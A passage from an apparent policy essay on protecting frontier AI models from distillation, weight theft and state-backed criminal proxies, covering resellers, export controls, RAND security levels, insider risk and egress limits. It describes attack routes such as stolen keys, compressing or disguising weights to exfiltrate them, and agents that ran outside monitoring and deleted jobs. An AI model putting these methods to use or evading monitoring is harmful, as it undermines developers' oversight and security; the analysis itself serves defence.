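The table covers different periods, so it is not a ranking. Anthropic sells a competing product, and the agencies may have relied partly on developers' own records, so their warning isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

The labs mostly got access through resellers, known as transfer stations, that open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The shell company sold access only to American models, and Anthropic thinks its purpose was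 to collect customers' conversations for training. SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, so it did not need an account for that material.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance video of a single person. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Export controls are supposed to keep American technology from users like these, but both used it without knowing it.

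### Companies, not gangs

The labs are commercial companies and the resellers are grey-market traders. They are not criminal gangs of the kind Russia shelters, although a reseller that uses stolen cards is committing fraud. If the agencies are right that Beijing knew and did nothing, this resembles the loosest kind of proxy relationship. But nobody has shown that Chinese officials arranged the access or received the results.

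The campaigns are still good evidence about intermediaries. State hackers or a criminal gang could use the same reseller networks, and their requests would be hard to find among tens of millions of others.

Distillation could also pass hacking ability to criminals who have no contact with the labs. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu collected answers to hacking problems from another American company's best model and used Claude to grade them. It had first tried Fable 5, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the answers. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so if the allegation is right, some of what a closed American model can do is already available to any gang with enough processors to run K3. However, nobody outside Moonshot knows how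 much of K3's ability came from distillation rather than the company's own work.

China's foreign ministry called the April memo's claims "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised in 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*.

Others see distillation as ordinary competition. CyberScoop points out that AI companies often distil other models in legitimate work, and that people are suing American developers for allegedly training on their writing and art without permission. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to labs doing it secretly and without authorisation. I think the objection is fair where a lab used stolen cards or misled its own customers, but much weaker where a lab bought conversations that somebody else had saved. The distinction matters little for the spread of dangerous capabilities, because the resulting model can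 do the same things either way.

### Checking who the customer is

Since intermediaries hide the real customer, sellers can complement export controls by checking who their customers are. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't.

Identity checks make mass fraud more expensive because a reseller needs thousands of convincing identities instead of just email addresses. They do less against stolen keys, which belong to real customers who have already passed the checks. They also cannot show who reads the answers after an approved customer receives them.

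Stricter vetting of organisations may work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved users can access. But with so few users, an attacker would have less traffic to hide in, so the small number of accounts may explain the lack of attempts as much as the vetting does.

Identity checks would probably hinder criminals more than states. A gang has to buy or steal an identity, whereas an intelligence service can issue genuine documents and set up a company with real offices and staff. As developers tighten their checks, a state could help a gang just by letting it open an account through such a company.

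### Hacking tools

The main international controls on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member writes these lists into its own law and decides whom to license. In 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", roughly, software that gets past a device's defences to take data or make the device run an outsider's instructions.

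The controls cover systems used to create, deliver and direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They do not cover the intrusion software itself, partly so that a traveller who takes an infected laptop abroad is not exporting a controlled item. Security researchers objected that the wording could still stop them from telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American version took effect only in March 2022.

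These controls have several limits. China, Iran and North Korea do not belong to the group that sets them. Russia does, and it can block new entries because the group works by consensus. Software is exempt once its author has published it, so the controls do not stop anyone from sharing a framework such as CyberStrikeAI. A member can also license sales that others would refuse. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a licence to export to many countries and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked files showed that some of the company's customers were repressive governments.

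The controls also depend on the exporter asking for permission. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker without applying for a licence, and prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets.

American export law has had clearer results against particular companies and people. In November 2021 BIS put the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List. In September 2021 three former members of the American intelligence services or armed forces agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle charges that included providing hacking services to a company in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. Export controls can therefore reach trained people as well as files, as long as those people still have assets or a career in the country enforcing the law.

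A general-purpose AI model probably falls outside the Wassenaar entry, which covers tools "specially designed" for intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-defended test network, but OpenAI did not build it only for that. If governments widened the definition to include such models, they would control software that millions of people also use for ordinary programming.

### Which controls slow whom?

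| Control | Effect on a state | Effect on a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slows training of its own frontier models | Little, because a gang needs few |
| Rented computing | Slows large training projects abroad | Almost none below the threshold |
| Model weights | Almost none, as no specific control is in force | Almost none |
| Hosted models | Some, mainly for restricted-access models | More, but resellers and stolen keys weaken it |
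| Hacking tools | Some, by restricting legal suppliers | Little, because criminals use published or stolen tools |

Chip controls have the strongest case of any export controls against a state, because chips are bulky and only a few companies can make them. They could also make a state less willing to host a model for criminals, since its own researchers couldn't use the processors that a gang was using. This effect would be small if the gang used only a few dozen processors, and it would disappear if the gang paid for its own.

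Chip controls and identity checks would do little to stop a state from running a finished model it has stolen, because the state would need few processors and no account with the developer. Chip controls may even give a state more reason to steal a model if training its own would take years and billions of dollars.

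## How can developers protect their models?

Export controls do little once someone has stolen a finished model, so the developer's own security matters a great deal. Developers have to protect both the weights and access to their hosted models. Both are harder to protect against a gang with a state's help, because developers usually plan their security around either criminals or states.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

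Most current thinking about protecting weights starts from RAND (2024), in which Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. The study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less secure copy. The other five are AI-specific attacks (including distillation), eavesdropping and other unusual routes into a network, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or planting a job candidate. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

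The study also sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can spend on one operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which describes a system that could probably stop attackers in that class.

| Attackers | People and time | Budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
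| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading states, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes about the same resources, even though an insider has far less money and far more access.

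The higher levels have more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A developer also has to cover all nine groups, since excellent software security doesn't help if an employee takes a bribe. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

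*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the methods developers use to make models better. These methods are harder to protect than weights because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for SL5, intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The US standards agency NIST (2026) put that draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop. NIST has also drafted its own recommendations for AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

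In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers could now build SL5 sites with proven technology. However, these sites would run only finished models, with few outside connections and software that rarely changes. That might suit a government's emergency service, but not a chatbot with millions of users.

### What developers say they can stop

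Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections, called ASL-3, that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic said these protections were meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. The company added that no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers.

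The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy also excluded from the attackers it covered about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. The company therefore acknowledged that it did not claim to stop the strongest proxies.

Other developers said less. In August 2025 xAI wrote that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its most important model information, but it did not say whether that included criminals backed by an intelligence service. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular abilities, up to SL4 for those that can automate AI research, though this doesn't mean the company has reached those levels. These are all the companies' own assessments, and outsiders can check very little of them.

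Competition discourages a company from protecting its models more than its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it could otherwise fall behind. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the new policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

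### Why proxies don't fit the ranking

RAND's scale rates a whole operation, and each class can do everything the classes below it can. A state-criminal partnership fits the scale poorly because the state may contribute only the one thing the gang lacks.

Suppose a developer has reached SL3. Its outer layer protects employees' accounts, and its inner layer lets people use the weights only through a narrow interface that makes copying them difficult. The first two columns below follow RAND's limits for money, people and time, and the rest is illustrative.

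| | Gang alone | State alone | State and gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 100 | 10, plus a few officers |
| Time | Several months | A year | A year or more |
| Money | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million, plus any state funding |
| Zero-days | Perhaps one, from a broker | Its own collection | One on loan |
| Inside help | A contractor it can bribe | Trained recruiters, intercepted messages | The state picks the contractor and the gang pays |
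| If caught | Arrest, if members travel | Sanctions | The state blames the gang |

Help from a state can make a gang much more likely to reach a model's weights, even if the partnership still has the size and budget of a crime syndicate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gang alone has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the outer layer of security and a 2 per cent chance of getting through the inner one. Its chance of reaching the weights is then 1 per cent. If the state gives it a zero-day that raises its chance at the inner layer to 40 per cent, its overall chance rises to 20 per cent.

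The state may give up very little by lending the zero-day. RAND points out that states build such tools to use repeatedly, so one more attack costs far less than developing the tool did. The main drawback is that the developer might discover the flaw and get it fixed.

A third layer would help a lot, provided the borrowed tool doesn't work on it. If that layer also stopped 98 per cent of the gang's attempts, its overall chance of success would fall from 20 to 0.4 per cent. This holds only if the layers are independent, though, and one well-placed insider might get past all three.

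A state can also use the simple methods criminals use. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and weak points in shared software. A security team that finds a contractor's password for sale may reset it and treat the matter as ordinary crime, even if an intelligence service has already bought it.

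AI weakens the ranking further, because RAND counts how many people an attacker has. Anthropic has caught a lone activist doing what used to take a team, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network for $168. A gang with $1 million can therefore do much more hacking than it could in 2024, if it can get a model that will assist with hacking.

### Insiders, contractors and suppliers

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. Peter Williams, for example, sold Trenchant's exploits while holding one of the company's most trusted positions. AI agents give insiders another way to act unnoticed. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, an employee's agents were working outside Anthropic's monitoring on computers with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake, but has no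 monitoring record to confirm it. It noticed the agents only because of the damage, and a careful thief would avoid causing any.

Contractors add many more people with access to a developer's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside companies, and that those companies, not Anthropic, vetted them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these people's conversations. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

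Suppliers can unintentionally give attackers access. Attackers can tamper with the open-source software that most AI development relies on, or steal a key from a customer, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. Physical equipment is a risk too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted-access model, on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

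One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A person familiar with the group told Bloomberg that it had not used the model for cyber-attacks. Nobody has publicly identified the members or linked them to a government or a criminal gang.

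Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating possible access through a vendor, and The Next Web reported that the company had found no effect on its core systems. In August, Anthropic reported that contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. The company said it ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached the weights or customers' data.

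This is probably the incident Bloomberg described, because the month, the model, the length of access and the contractor involvement all match. The two accounts differ on how the group got in, but the guess and the key could have been steps in the same break-in.

The group used a contractor, a leak at another company and some guesswork, and did not need a state's resources. A state or gang could have paid the same contractor. But the group got only hosted access, and copying the weights would have been far harder.

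### North Korea's hired workers

North Korea places its own people inside foreign companies. Thousands of its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send most of their pay to the government. They depend on paid intermediaries abroad, who are much closer to being proxies than the workers are.

Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, was one of these intermediaries. Employers posted laptops to her home, believing that their new employees lived there. Chapman kept the laptops running so that workers overseas could log in and appear to be in the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

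Background checks don't reliably catch these workers, because they apply under real people's identities. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a clean background check. It discovered the problem only when the new employee's laptop started loading malware. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers were using Claude to pass interviews and to do jobs they could not have done without it.

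Most North Korean remote workers seem to want wages, but some have taken more than that. American prosecutors alleged in June 2025 that one scheme gave someone overseas access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. No public case shows a North Korean worker reaching a frontier model's weights. A developer can make that less likely by meeting new staff in person and handing over laptops only at an office, though it would lose some good remote applicants.

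### Limiting what can leave

Model weights are unusually easy to guard in one respect, because they are so large. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, and a developer can limit how much data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever their method.

Suppose a data centre normally sends its customers 40 gigabytes of text a day, and the developer limits outgoing data to 44 gigabytes a day. A thief who uses only the spare 4 gigabytes needs 250 days to copy one terabyte of model weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a thief can compress the weights first. Compressing them to a tenth of their size would shorten the theft to 25 days.

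The developer can also compress the customers' text, which usually shrinks more easily than weights. If the text shrinks to 10 gigabytes a day, the developer can lower the limit to 11, leaving 1 gigabyte a day for the thief, who then needs 100 days to take even the compressed weights. The thief could instead disguise the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether answers came from the model, which could lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

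RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others said they would not work and would seriously harm legitimate users. A tight limit could slow the service when demand is high. The SL5 draft also requires researchers to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues admit might make training a model across several sites infeasible. Limits also don't prevent someone from stealing a login or describing a training method in conversation.

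### Protecting weights while they run

Developers can encrypt stored weights, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains, the hardware proves that it is running approved software in a secure environment and encrypts the contents of its memory. Someone who takes over the rest of the server should then see only unreadable data.

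RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach in 2024, but it was not yet ready for large-scale use. Two years later, the SL5 draft still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to get the weights out. Fixing the hardware takes years, so developers have to persuade chip makers to start long before the fixes are needed.

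### Splitting authority and vetting staff

A developer can require two people to approve any access to the weights, as Anthropic does. It can also reduce the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Developers can reduce the risk of insider theft by letting fewer people copy the weights and requiring two people to do it together. Suppose 50 people can each copy the weights alone, and a gang or state has a 1 per cent chance of recruiting each of them in a year. The chance that it recruits at least one is 39 per cent. With ten people, it is 10 per cent. If copying also takes two of those ten, the chance of recruiting enough of them is only 0.4 per cent. The real risk would be higher than 0.4 per cent, because a recruiter who has one employee can use that person to approach another.

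Waiting for a colleague's approval before each experiment slows researchers down, so they will run fewer experiments. RAND suggests letting people work with the model through interfaces that don't allow copying, so that most never need direct access to the weights.

Vetting employees makes it harder to recruit insiders, but it is slow and intrusive. The SL5 draft has five tiers of vetting, the highest of which involves interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions after an employee leaves. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help. Developers also hire worldwide, and strict vetting could drive away good researchers or lead to discrimination against people from particular countries.

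### Customers, staged access and governments

Checking customers and storing their requests helps a developer notice hostile use that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason. It says that looking across many requests has already exposed several attacks made with compromised accounts. However, customers who handle medical or legal secrets may not want an AI company to store their data.

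Releasing a model in stages limits the number of accounts that an attacker can steal and gives defenders time to fix flaws. It also denies the model to defenders who are not on the access list, such as small companies and many foreign hospitals. The Mythos incident shows that the list has to include everyone who can reach the model through a supplier.

Anthropic expects that as developers restrict accounts and make distillation harder, attackers will find stealing model weights relatively more attractive. A developer that improves its customer checks should therefore improve the security of its weights at the same time.

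Governments can help developers find threats that companies cannot see themselves. An intelligence service may know that a gang has received a new exploit or that a foreign officer has approached a contractor. The American think tank IFP wants the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to help audit the software that AI developers use. But agencies may withhold a warning to protect a source, and a company that shares data with one government may lose the trust of customers elsewhere. The NSA's involvement also does not guarantee security, because its own tools have been stolen.

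### Does strict security cost too much?

Many researchers object that strict security slows useful work, including safety research. RAND accepts that SL4 and SL5 require real sacrifices in productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that protecting research methods could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company that makes these sacrifices alone could lose its lead to a less careful rival.

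The cost of securing a model differs greatly by security level. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice that any large company should follow, and much of SL3 fits into a normal business. Developers could reserve the strictest measures for their most dangerous models. Governments could also require the same level from every leading company, so that careful companies would not fall behind the others. The requirement would not bind foreign competitors, but they would get the model anyway if it were stolen.

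Another objection is that strict security concentrates power. If only a few companies and governments can use the best models, independent researchers will find it harder to examine them, and smaller countries will depend on whoever owns them. A government could also use security as an excuse to take control of a company's research.

Securing a model's weights doesn't by itself decide who may use the model, since millions of people can use a hosted model without being able to copy it. Good security can also limit the power of those in charge. According to thezvi, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. The distinction between securing weights and restricting use holds well for SL3 and perhaps SL4. It is weaker for SL5, because a site with almost no outside connections can serve few people, and RAND recommends such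 sites mainly for national security and emergencies.

### After a theft

A developer can still reduce the damage after its weights are stolen. If the thief copied only encrypted files, protecting the keys may be enough. Otherwise, the thief also needs the model's design. RAND warns that a thief might infer it from the weights, so keeping the design secret would delay the thief, but probably not for long.

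If a model is stolen, the developer should quickly tell governments and other AI companies, even though the news would be embarrassing and could hurt its share price. It could also give trusted defenders the same model without its usual limits, to help them find and fix the flaws a gang would look for. Defenders would gain most in the first weeks, before the thief has a large operation running. Meanwhile, police could search for rented servers the thief is using, though not inside a safe haven.

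*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also discusses forensic watermarks, hidden marks that help show where a stolen model came from. If each site held a slightly different version of the model, a watermark might reveal which site it was stolen from. A watermark would be most useful if a gang rented the model out, because investigators could pose as customers and test it. If a state kept the model on its own servers and gave access to only one gang, investigators might never be able to test it.
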